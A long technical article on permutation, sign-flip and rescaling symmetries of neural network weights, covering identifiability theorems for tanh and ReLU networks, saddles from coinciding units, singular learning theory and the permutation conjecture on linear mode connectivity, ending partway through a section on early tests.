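# Permutation and sign symmetries of hidden units, and why a network's function does not fix its weights

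## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and different settings of the weights can give exactly the same function. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so reordering them along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. In some networks, the function also stays the same when the signs of a hidden unit's incoming weights, including its bias, and outgoing weights are all reversed. These permutation and sign symmetries are the simplest cause of non-identifiability, which means that the function a network computes does not determine its weights. Non-identifiability matters when comparing or averaging the weights of two networks. It also violates an assumption of the standard statistical theory of model fitting, that each function corresponds to only one setting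 of the parameters.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show how the symmetries work. It takes an input vector x and computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and the matching entry of b₁ is that unit's bias. The unit multiplies each input by its incoming weight, adds the products and the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to the sum. The matching column of W₂ holds the unit's outgoing weights, which set how much it contributes to each output. In early work, σ was mostly the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by σ(z) = max(0, z).

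Training fits f to a set of examples. A loss function measures the misfit, for instance as the mean squared difference between f(x) and the desired output. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Because the loss depends on the weights only through f, two weight settings with the same f have the same loss, on the training examples and on any others.

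### Deriving and counting the symmetries

Let P be a permutation matrix, a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders the entries of a vector. Because σ acts on each entry separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Now replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ, where the transpose Pᵀ undoes the reordering. The new network computes

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = f(x).

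The permutation symmetry holds for any activation that all the units share. The sign-flip symmetry needs an odd activation such as tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Negating a unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its output, and negating its outgoing weights reverses it back. The logistic sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is not odd, but it satisfies s(z) = 1 − s(−z). Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that the same flip works for the sigmoid if the next layer's biases are adjusted to cancel the leftover constant.

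Take a network with one input, two hidden units and all biases zero that computes f(x) = 2 tanh(x) − tanh(3x). Write each unit as a pair, incoming weight first and outgoing weight second. The units are then (1, 2) and (3, −1). Each has a flipped version, (−1, −2) and (−3, 1), and the two can stand in either order, so the function has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 weight settings of this kind. They are the equivalent copies of the network. Five of them are:

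| First unit | Second unit | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, −1) | 2 tanh(x) − tanh(3x) |
| (−1, −2) | (3, −1) | −2 tanh(−x) − tanh(3x) |
| (1, 2) | (−3, 1) | 2 tanh(x) + tanh(−3x) |
| (−1, −2) | (−3, 1) | −2 tanh(−x) + tanh(−3x) |
| (3, −1) | (1, 2) | −tanh(3x) + 2 tanh(x) |

The remaining three come from flipping signs in the last row.

A layer of m hidden units has m! possible orders and 2ᵐ choices of sign, which gives 2ᵐ · m! equivalent copies of the weights. For m = 10 that is about 3.7 billion. In a network with several hidden layers, one can reorder and flip the units of each layer independently, as long as one adjusts the next layer's weights to match, so the counts for the layers multiply. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, who published a method for matching the units of two networks in 2022, counted only permutations and found about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three hidden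 layers of 512 units. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, they found 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹.

### The geometry of the copies

Robert Hecht-Nielsen drew attention to these transformations in *On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces* (1990) and asked whether they are the only ones. His question can be read as being about rules that apply to the whole weight space and preserve every function. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen worked out the geometry of such rules for tanh networks in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993). The permutations and sign flips form a direct product of Weyl groups, which are finite groups generated by reflections.

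The reflections appear if we plot one number per unit, such as its incoming weight in the example, as a point (w₁, w₂) in the plane. Flipping the first unit reflects the plane in the line w₁ = 0, and flipping the second reflects it in the line w₂ = 0. Swapping the units reflects it in the line w₁ = w₂, and swapping them with both signs flipped reflects it in the line w₁ = −w₂. These four lines cut the plane into eight identical wedges, each containing one copy of the network. For instance, the wedge w₁ > w₂ > 0 contains only the copy (3, −1), (1, 2). A search through weight space could therefore stay within one wedge and still reach every function the network can compute. For ten units, the wedge is one part in 3.7 billion of the space.

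Chen and colleagues also showed that all the copies of an optimal weight vector lie on one sphere, because reordering numbers and changing their signs doesn't change the sum of their squares. In the example, the sum is 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15 for all eight copies. A penalty on large weights, which many training recipes add to the loss, therefore takes the same value at every copy. Chen and Hecht-Nielsen had reported earlier, in *On the geometry of feedforward neural network weight spaces* (1991), that the average distance between copies of a minimum on a fixed sphere goes to zero as the number of weights grows. This can only be true of neighbouring copies. Two copies picked at random stay about √2 times the radius apart, since the random signs make their inner product zero on average.

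The practical gain was modest. Reed and Marks cite a test with simulated annealing, a random search method, in which restricting the search to one wedge roughly halved the time on a toy problem with two inputs. They see no reason to restrict gradient descent, since all the wedges are alike, and they add that it stays in its starting wedge anyway. This last claim does not hold in general. When a single unit v·tanh(wx) is fitted to the target −tanh(x), starting from w = 0.1 and v = 2, gradient descent moves w down through zero while v stays positive, and so crosses from one wedge to the other.

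### When there are no other symmetries

Hecht-Nielsen's question has a harder version. Given one particular network, could some quite different setting of the weights, which no general rule connects to it, happen to compute the same function? Héctor Sussmann settled this in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer, in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*. If two such networks are irreducible and agree on every input, then they have the same number of hidden units, and each is an equivalent copy of the other. Irreducible means that one cannot remove a hidden unit, or merge it with another, without changing the function. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), restates the condition as a checklist. A network is reducible if

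- a unit has outgoing weight zero, or
- a unit has incoming weight zero, or
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias, or
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias except for an overall minus sign.

A network that passes all four tests is irreducible, and no network with fewer hidden units computes its function.

The theorem follows from a fact about linear independence. If two irreducible networks agree everywhere, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh terms equal to a constant. Sussmann's key lemma is that this can happen only if each term cancels against an identical term or against its mirror image under tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Every unit of one network must therefore equal a unit of the other up to sign.

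Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, give an argument for the one-layer case that uses complex numbers. The function tanh(z) has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at z = ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. The poles of tanh(wx + b) therefore lie directly above and below the real point −b/w, and the lowest one above the real axis is at height π/(2|w|). In a sum of such terms, a term with the largest |w| has a pole at least as close to the axis as any other term's. Another term can share that pole only if it has the same |w| and the same b/w, which makes the two units equal up to sign. Irreducibility excludes this, so nothing cancels the pole and the sum cannot be constant.

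The same reasoning recovers the weights of the example from its function. The lowest pole of f above the real axis is at iπ/6, so some unit has |w| = 3. Near this pole f behaves like −1/3 divided by the distance to it, and for a unit with outgoing weight v that coefficient is v/w. The unit is therefore (3, −1) or (−3, 1). After this unit's contribution is subtracted from f, the lowest remaining pole is at iπ/2 with coefficient 2, which gives (1, 2) or (−1, −2). The poles and their coefficients determine v/w and |w| for each unit but not the sign of w or the order of the units, so the possible weights are exactly the eight copies.

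All this assumes that the networks agree on the function's whole domain. Vlačić and Bölcskei note that networks agreeing only on a finite training sample can differ in more ways.

Extensions soon followed. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, determined which pairs of weight vectors give the same function for one hidden layer and a quite general activation. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved uniqueness under weak conditions for continuous-time feedback networks, whose units feed back into one another.

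Fefferman and Markel gave the first proof for deep tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993), where they also used the poles to recover the network's structure. A unit in the second layer applies tanh to a quantity that becomes infinite at the poles of the first layer. Near such a point, this quantity takes infinitely many of the values at which tanh has a pole, so new poles accumulate around the old one. Each further layer adds another level of accumulation. The number of levels gives the depth of the network, and the spacing of the poles gives the weights up to sign. The proof needs side conditions: no weight is zero, the biases in a layer are nonzero and differ in size, and the ratio of two weights that leave the same unit is not a fraction with a small denominator. The example network violates the last two, with its zero biases and its ratio of 3, but is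 still unique by Sussmann's theorem. The conditions are therefore not necessary for uniqueness, and Fefferman asked for minimal ones. Vlačić and Bölcskei found them in 2020. For tanh networks with any feed-forward wiring, including connections that skip layers, it is enough that every unit has some route to the output and that no two units with the same inputs are equal up to sign.

### Reducible networks

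If a third hidden unit is added to the example without changing the function, the weight settings that give this function form continuous families instead of isolated points. If the new unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight and bias can take any values. If its incoming weight is zero, it contributes only a constant, which the output bias can offset. The new unit can also duplicate an existing one, since two units with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weights a and 2 − a together give 2 tanh(x) for every a.

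Farrugia-Roberts described these families completely for one hidden layer and proved that any two reducible tanh networks with the same function and the same number of units are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function does not change. The path uses a silent unit as temporary storage. One first changes its incoming weight and bias to those of the unit to be moved, which has no effect while its outgoing weight is zero, and then gradually shifts the outgoing weight from the old unit to the new one. This leaves the old unit silent and free for the next move, and three such moves exchange two units. The eight copies of the example, which are isolated from one another in a two-unit network, therefore belong to one connected set in a three-unit network. If at least half of the units are redundant, seven segments are always enough.

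Reducible networks occupy zero volume in weight space, so drawing weights at random almost never produces one. Farrugia-Roberts reasonably objects that training does not draw weights at random and may favour the simpler solutions that networks with redundant units represent. Units that coincide also produce saddles and flat valleys in the loss.

### ReLU networks

How much freedom remains depends on the activation. Without any activation a one-hidden-layer network is just the matrix product W₂W₁, which equals (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁) for every invertible matrix R. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from this case, and its author guesses that nonlinear networks keep some of the continuous freedom. For irreducible tanh networks Sussmann's theorem rules that out. For ReLU the guess is right. (Attention and normalization layers have symmetries of their own, which matter for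 merging models.)

ReLU is not odd, so it lacks the sign-flip symmetry. But max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z) for every positive λ, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged. For example, a unit with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight −1 can instead have 6 and −1/2, or 0.003 and −1000. Each hidden unit adds one continuous direction along which the weights can be rescaled, and the equivalent settings no longer lie on a sphere. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) cites a 2017 result of Dinh and colleagues that rescaling can make the curvature of the loss at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing the function.

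Are permutation and rescaling the only symmetries, then? For one hidden layer, the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) credits Petzka and colleagues with a proof that they are, unless two units switch on along the same line or plane. Put like that, the claim is too strong. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a counterexample with two inputs and three units. Writing σ for ReLU,

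σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6 = σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The three units switch on along three different lines. On the right-hand side of the equation, each unit is active on the opposite side of its line, which no positive rescaling can achieve. The equation relies on the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Replacing σ(z) with σ(−z) leaves a linear term, and here the three linear terms add up to a constant, which the output bias absorbs.

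Ramakrishnan proved that, apart from redundancies like those in the checklist above, this identity is the only further source of symmetry in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It produces a symmetry only when the incoming weights of the units whose incoming weights are negated, each multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight, sum to zero. A small change to the weights breaks this condition, so networks with no symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling are dense in weight space, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any given network.

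In deep ReLU networks, kinks in the function help identify the weights, as poles do for tanh networks. A first-layer unit switches on along a flat boundary in input space, and the function has a kink there. A deeper unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, so the bends show which units come first. But if all the units in a later layer are off around part of a boundary, the function is constant there and has no kink. Earlier theorems therefore covered only certain architectures, such as networks whose layers never widen.

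*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extended these results to every network whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. Each such architecture has a positive-volume region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. The number of independent directions in which the function can vary is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, this is 13 − 3 = 10.

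They also constructed a region of positive volume in weight space where this fails, although no smaller version of the network computes the same function. The weights there can vary continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing the output. Having no redundant units is enough for uniqueness in tanh networks but not in deep ReLU networks.

A network's function does not always determine even its number of layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a network with two hidden layers and one with a single hidden layer that compute the same function, so no symmetry acting within one layer can turn one into the other. A simple example is σ(1 − σ(1 − x)) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1), where both sides equal x clipped to [0, 1].

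## What the symmetries do to the loss surface and to learning theory

All equivalent copies of a network compute the same function, so every minimum of the loss recurs at each of them. This makes the loss non-convex in almost all cases. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so a convex loss would stay at its minimum value everywhere between two copies of a minimum. In the example network 2 tanh(x) − tanh(3x), halfway between the copies (1, 2), (3, −1) and (3, −1), (1, 2), both units are (2, 1/2) and the network computes tanh(2x). The average of all eight copies has every weight at zero, so it computes the zero function. If the loss were convex and the example network minimized it, tanh(2x) and the zero function would have to fit the data equally well.

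The symmetries affect training at weight settings between the many equal minima, where two units coincide. The minima themselves do no harm, because gradient descent only has to reach one of them.

### Units that coincide

Let u and v each list all the weights of one hidden unit (incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights). With the other weights held fixed, the permutation symmetry means L(u, v) = L(v, u) for the loss L. Differentiating this shows that the gradient with respect to u at the point (u, v) equals the gradient with respect to v at (v, u). If u = v, the two units therefore have the same gradient, so gradient descent moves both by the same step and they stay identical for the rest of training. A one-hidden-layer network that starts with all its units identical can never do better than a network with a single unit, which is one reason training starts from random weights.

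Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two "units" of one number each and the loss

L(u, v) = log(1 + ½[(u + v − 3)² + (uv − 2)²]).

The minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1), where the loss is zero. If u = v at the start, gradient descent with small steps stays on the diagonal and ends at u = v = ∛3 ≈ 1.44, where the loss is about 0.01. The gradient is zero there, but the point is a saddle because the loss rises along the diagonal and falls on either side of it. If u and v differ even slightly, gradient descent goes on to one of the minima.

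Şimşek and colleagues also proved a converse for gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Units that start different never become identical in finite time, though they can approach each other indefinitely. The theorem applies to incoming and outgoing weights together, so two units can still have equal incoming weights at some moment if their outgoing weights differ.

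*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) extends the argument to every symmetry that reflects weight space. Each reflection leaves a set of points in place, and at those points the gradient has no component leading out of the set. This holds for each training example separately, so it also holds for the small random batches used in stochastic gradient descent.

Ziyin identifies two influences that can push the weights onto the mirror: weight decay and the randomness of the batches. Weight decay adds a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared weights. Replacing u and v by their average lowers this penalty by γ|u − v|²/2, which for a large enough γ outweighs any rise in the rest of the loss. To see the effect of random batches, suppose half the batches multiply a small difference between two units by 2 and the other half multiply it by 0.1. The average factor is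 1.05, so gradient descent on the full data would slowly drive the units apart. But a batch of one kind followed by a batch of the other multiplies the difference by 0.2, so stochastic gradient descent brings the units together.

For evidence from a realistic network, Ziyin trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With weight decay, the units of the second-to-last layer fell into blocks with strongly correlated activity. Without it, such blocks were rare. This fits the theory, but units can have correlated activity without having equal weights, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the usual amounts of weight decay are large enough.

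### Splitting a unit

Widening a network by splitting a hidden unit in two also creates coinciding units. If the original unit has incoming weights w (bias included) and outgoing weight v, both copies keep w, and their outgoing weights are tv and (1 − t)v. As with the duplicated unit described earlier, the function is the same for every t, so the wider network's loss is constant along a straight line in weight space.

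Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that every point on this line is a critical point (one with zero gradient) if the smaller network is at a critical point. The derivative of the total loss with respect to a unit's outgoing weight is Σ ℓ′σ(w·x), where the sum is over the examples and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the network's output. The derivative with respect to the incoming weights is the outgoing weight times Σ ℓ′σ′(w·x)x. Both sums are zero in the smaller network, and the same sums appear for each of the new units.

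Whether training can get stuck on the line depends on what happens when the two units move apart. Shift the incoming weights of one by (1 − t)δ and those of the other by −tδ. The first-order effects on the function cancel, and the loss changes by

½ t(1 − t) δᵀAδ, where A = v Σ ℓ′σ″(w·x) xxᵀ.

Suppose the smaller network is at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. If δᵀAδ is positive for every nonzero δ, the points with t between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If δᵀAδ is always negative, the local minima lie outside that interval. If it takes both signs, the whole line consists of saddles.

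Fukumizu and Amari presented this as the first formal proof that such networks have local minima in general. To check it, they fitted one logistic unit to 100 noisy samples of 2s(x) − s(4x), where s is the logistic sigmoid, and then split the unit. With one input and no bias, A is a single number, here 1.91, so the theorem predicts local minima between t = 0 and t = 1. They computed the loss at a million random points close to the middle of this segment, and it was higher at every point than on the segment. In another simulation, they started a network with three tanh units near such a segment and trained it on one example at a time. The loss barely fell for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped steeply. They attribute the drop to the randomness of the updates, which moves the weights along the segment until they reach the saddles beyond its end.

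Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks of up to five hidden units from ordinary random starts on a function of two inputs. Without biases, 10 to 30% of the runs ended on a segment of this kind, but adding biases removed almost all such segments.

They found that training does often reach a related structure, long channels parallel to the lines of saddles. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two units approach each other while their outgoing weights go to +∞ and −∞. A large multiple of the difference between two nearly equal units approximates a derivative, so in the limit the pair computes cσ(w·x) + (q·x)σ′(w·x) for some number c and vector q. The loss falls so slowly along a channel that the channel looks like an ordinary flat minimum, and the runs reached losses there similar to those at ordinary minima.

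*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) classifies the results of splitting a unit into any number of parts, for smooth activations and a single output. Splitting a unit at a saddle gives only saddles. Splitting a unit at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction gives either a mixture of minima and saddles or only saddles. Widening a network this way therefore never turns a saddle into a local minimum, and it usually makes it possible to escape a local minimum.

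### Paths between the copies

Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, used coinciding units to build a path from a minimum to its copy with two units swapped. They moved the two units' incoming weights together in small steps, retraining the other weights after each step. Once the incoming weights matched, they shifted the outgoing weights, without changing the function, until these matched too. Swapping the units at this point changes no weights, so retracing the path with the units swapped leads to the other copy.

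They tried this on networks with two hidden layers of 10 to 25 units, which had to reproduce the outputs of a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In most cases the loss rose all the way to the meeting point, which makes that point a saddle. The rise was smaller in wider networks, and accuracy on the training digits fell only slightly.

At a meeting point in a layer of r units, any of the r − 1 distinct units can be the doubled one, and each choice allows r!/2 orders. There are therefore (r − 1)/2 meeting points for every reordered copy of the minimum, or 4.5 for a layer of ten units.

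Brea and colleagues also state that if the next layer has K units, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has at least K zero eigenvalues at a meeting point. A zero eigenvalue marks a direction in which the gradient does not change to first order. They argue that each of the K outgoing weights can be divided between the two units in a different proportion without changing the function. These divisions form a K-dimensional set of equal loss, but the gradient generally stays zero only if all K proportions are the same, as Fukumizu and Amari had already noted for networks with several outputs. In general, then, only one zero eigenvalue is certain. Şimşek and colleagues, who include Brea, later proved the lower count of one zero eigenvalue for each extra unit.

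If K is at least two, some points arbitrarily close to the meeting point have the same loss and a nonzero gradient, so the loss can fall from there. The meeting point is then a saddle and cannot trap gradient descent. This is consistent with the rarity of such traps outside very small networks.

The loss has to rise along the path of Brea and colleagues because the network has no spare unit. Şimşek and colleagues assume that the smallest network that fits the data perfectly is unique up to the order of its units. A hidden layer of r units then gives r! isolated minima. They prove that adding one unit to each hidden layer joins these minima into a single connected set of zero loss. As in the three-unit tanh network described earlier, a silent unit serves as temporary storage while the others change places.

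For r = 2 and one extra unit, the set consists of 12 flat pieces. In six of them, one unit contributes nothing to the output, and in the other six, two units have the same incoming weights. The pieces meet at angles, so the straight line between two copies can cross a region of higher loss.

Şimşek and colleagues suggest that such counts explain why wide networks are easier to train. They counted the flat pieces of perfect fits and the flat sets of critical points that come from splitting units of narrower networks. When r is large and there are few extra units, the critical sets far outnumber the pieces of perfect fits. With many extra units, the reverse is true. In their experiments on data generated by a four-unit network, five-unit networks reached a perfect fit from only some of 50 random starts, while 45-unit networks always did.

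The counts only partly explain this. The formulas give 360 flat pieces of perfect fits for the five-unit network, against 150 critical sets for each distinct critical point of a three-unit network. The number of such sets also does not measure how much of weight space leads to them.

### Regular and singular models

Silent and coinciding units also undermine the standard statistical theory of model fitting. As a statistical model, a network assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs, such as f(x) plus Gaussian noise. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how strongly this distribution responds to small changes in the weights. A model is regular if no two weight settings give the same distribution and the Fisher information is positive in every direction, and singular otherwise.

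Fukumizu proved in 1996 that in one-hidden-layer tanh networks the Fisher information vanishes in some direction exactly when the network is reducible. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2001), in *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons*, point out that standard model-selection methods, such as Akaike's information criterion, do not apply to reducible networks. Akaike's criterion adds a penalty for every parameter, even one that has no effect.

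Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to replace the parameter count. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain its central quantity through volumes. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near the best setting is a quadratic bowl. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means more of weight space is nearly optimal.

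The coefficient also governs Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior distribution φ over the weights and reweights it by how well each setting fits the data. Let Lₙ(w) be the average loss on n examples, measured as negative log-probability. The free energy,

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

is low when the model as a whole gives the data a high probability. Watanabe proved that for large n

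Fₙ = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where w* is a best setting and O(1) stands for terms that do not grow with n. Most of the integral comes from settings within about 1/n of the best loss. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of this gives the two middle terms.

Finitely many isolated copies change only the constant term in Fₙ. If the prior treats all copies alike, each contributes the same amount to the integral, so N copies lower Fₙ by log N. For the 3.7 billion copies of a ten-unit tanh layer, this is about 22. With one input and one output, such a network has 31 parameters, so at n = 1000 its λ log n term is 15.5 × 6.9 ≈ 107. The 22 is not negligible compared with 107, but it stays fixed as n grows.

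### An example with two parameters

The model y = a tanh(bx) + noise shows what does change λ. Suppose first that the true function is a₀ tanh(b₀x), with a₀ and b₀ both nonzero. The sign-flip symmetry gives two best settings, (a₀, b₀) and (−a₀, −b₀). Near each, a and b affect the function in independent ways, so the loss is a quadratic bowl. So λ = 2/2 = 1 and m = 1, and the second copy only lowers the free energy by log 2 ≈ 0.7.

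Now suppose that the true function is zero. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then perfect, so the best settings form a cross instead of two points. Near the centre of the cross tanh(bx) ≈ bx, and the excess loss is proportional to a²b². Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the region a²b² < ε has area

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The factor √ε gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithm gives m = 2. Elsewhere on the cross, the loss grows as the square of the distance from the cross, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The crossing therefore affects only the multiplicity m.

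At n = 1000, the terms λ log n − (m − 1) log log n come to 6.9 if the true function is nonzero and to 3.45 − 1.93 ≈ 1.5 if it is zero. A parameter count would give 6.9 in both cases. The coefficient λ is smaller when the true function is zero because the unit contributes nothing to the output. The sign-flip symmetry cannot cause the difference, since it is present in both cases.

Continuous symmetries also lower λ, even in networks without redundant units. The ReLU network described earlier has 13 parameters, but rescaling leaves only ten independent directions. If the loss is quadratic in those ten, λ is 5 instead of 6.5.

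### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of λ are available for few models. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient, which uses only the volume near one trained network w*, and estimate it by sampling. The sampler takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise, while a quadratic penalty keeps it near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

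In a quadratic bowl with d dimensions, the noise raises the loss by d/(2nβ) on average, so the formula returns d/2. In a flatter region, the loss rises less, so the estimate is lower.

They tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation function and whose exact coefficients Miki Aoyagi had derived. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18 no exact value exists, so only comparisons between estimates are meaningful. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. Their experiments support the conjecture that the penalty leaves the coefficient unchanged.

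A complex function can have a low λ. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has a lower λ (1/16) than the identity (1/2) only because of how the weight enters the formula.

Sampling takes a lot of computation in large networks, but calculation can replace part of it where the symmetries are known. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention, the operation in a transformer network that sets how strongly each item of the input draws on the others. The score between items i and j depends on hᵢᵀABᵀhⱼ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are vectors describing the items, and A and B are the d × k query and key matrices. The score depends on A and B only through the product ABᵀ, so one can insert any invertible k × k matrix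 and its inverse between A and Bᵀ without changing it, as in a network without an activation. This gives a continuous symmetry with k² dimensions.

In their setting, A and B are the only trainable weights, and a "teacher" network of the same form generates the data. If the teacher's product has full rank k, they prove that λ = (2dk − k²)/2 and m = 1, so one can simply subtract the symmetry from the parameter count. If its rank r is below k, then

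λ = ½[r(2d − r) + (d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and m is 2 if k − r is odd and 1 otherwise. For d = 64 and k = 16, half the parameter count is 1024. Subtracting the symmetry gives 896, which is correct at full rank, but for a teacher of rank 8 the coefficient is only 696. With d = k = 1 and r = 0, the formula gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as in the tanh example with a true function of zero.

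The proof requires that every change to the product ABᵀ alters the attention pattern on some inputs, which one has to check for the data at hand. For r < k, it covers only teacher matrices whose unused columns are zero and the images of those matrices under the symmetry. The paper contains no experiments, and Varadarajan and colleagues leave the comparison of their exact values with sampling estimates to future work.

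## Are trained networks the same up to a permutation: the conjecture and Git Re-Basin

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights and example order usually reach about the same loss with very different weights. Some of the difference must come from the symmetries, since each run can end at any of a network's equivalent copies. Researchers have mostly tested whether the symmetries account for nearly all of it by averaging the two networks' weights and looking at what the resulting network computes.

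### Why plain averaging fails

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two networks of the same shape, and L the loss. The loss barrier between them is the largest value, over all α from 0 to 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

The first term is the loss at a point on the straight line between the two weight settings. The bracket interpolates between the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity ("mode" here means a minimum). The barrier is usually highest near the midpoint, so many experiments measure it only there.

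There can be a loss barrier between a network and a permuted copy of itself. The example network 2 tanh(x) − tanh(3x) has units (1, 2) and (3, −1), and averaging its weights with those of its swapped copy gives tanh(2x). At x = 1, this is 0.96 instead of 0.53, so if the loss is the squared error at that point, the barrier is 0.19. Undoing the swap makes the two weight settings identical, which removes the barrier.

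Reordering units is not always enough to align tanh networks. If the copy is (−1, −2), (−3, 1), averaging it with the original gives the zero function, and reordering its units before averaging gives −3 tanh(x). Alignment then needs a signed permutation, which flips signs as well as reordering units. The experiments below use ReLU networks, which have no sign-flip symmetry. In convolutional networks, permutations reorder whole channels instead of single units.

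### The conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the barriers between trained networks come from the order of the units alone. More precisely, they conjectured that for any sufficiently wide feedforward network, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends with high probability in a set of solutions that can be permuted so that the barrier between any two of them is close to zero. The conjecture allows exceptions for narrow networks, occasional training runs and minima that SGD does not reach.

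The conjecture also leaves out the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, because SGD tends to balance a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Without that tendency, the conjecture would fail. For example, the unit halfway between the equivalent ReLU units (3, −1) and (0.003, −1000) has an output 250 times too large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows more generally that, for activations that allow rescaling, the barrier between two minima can be arbitrarily large even after permutation.

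*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim that networks "can be permuted" to connect them. In the weak version, every pair of networks has a permutation that connects that pair. In the strong version, each network has a single permutation such that all the permuted networks are connected with one another. If only the weak version holds, aligning B with A and C with A can still leave a barrier between B and C. Averaging three or more networks therefore requires the strong version, as does the idea that all solutions share a single bowl-shaped basin.

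Sharma and colleagues also noticed that the formal statement of the conjecture matches neither version. It requires one permutation of θ₁ that works for every θ₂ in S, with θ₂ unchanged. But training is equally likely to produce θ₂'s units in any order, so a permutation chosen without looking at θ₂ cannot make a barrier less likely. Read literally, the formal statement therefore implies that wide networks need no alignment. Entezari and colleagues clearly did not intend this, although *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports something like it for very wide networks.

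### The first tests

Entezari and colleagues found that, without any alignment, the barrier in shallow networks rises with width, peaks at about the size needed to fit the training data, and then falls. The barrier also rises steeply with depth. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it was 0.02 for a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and 0.89 for ResNet18.

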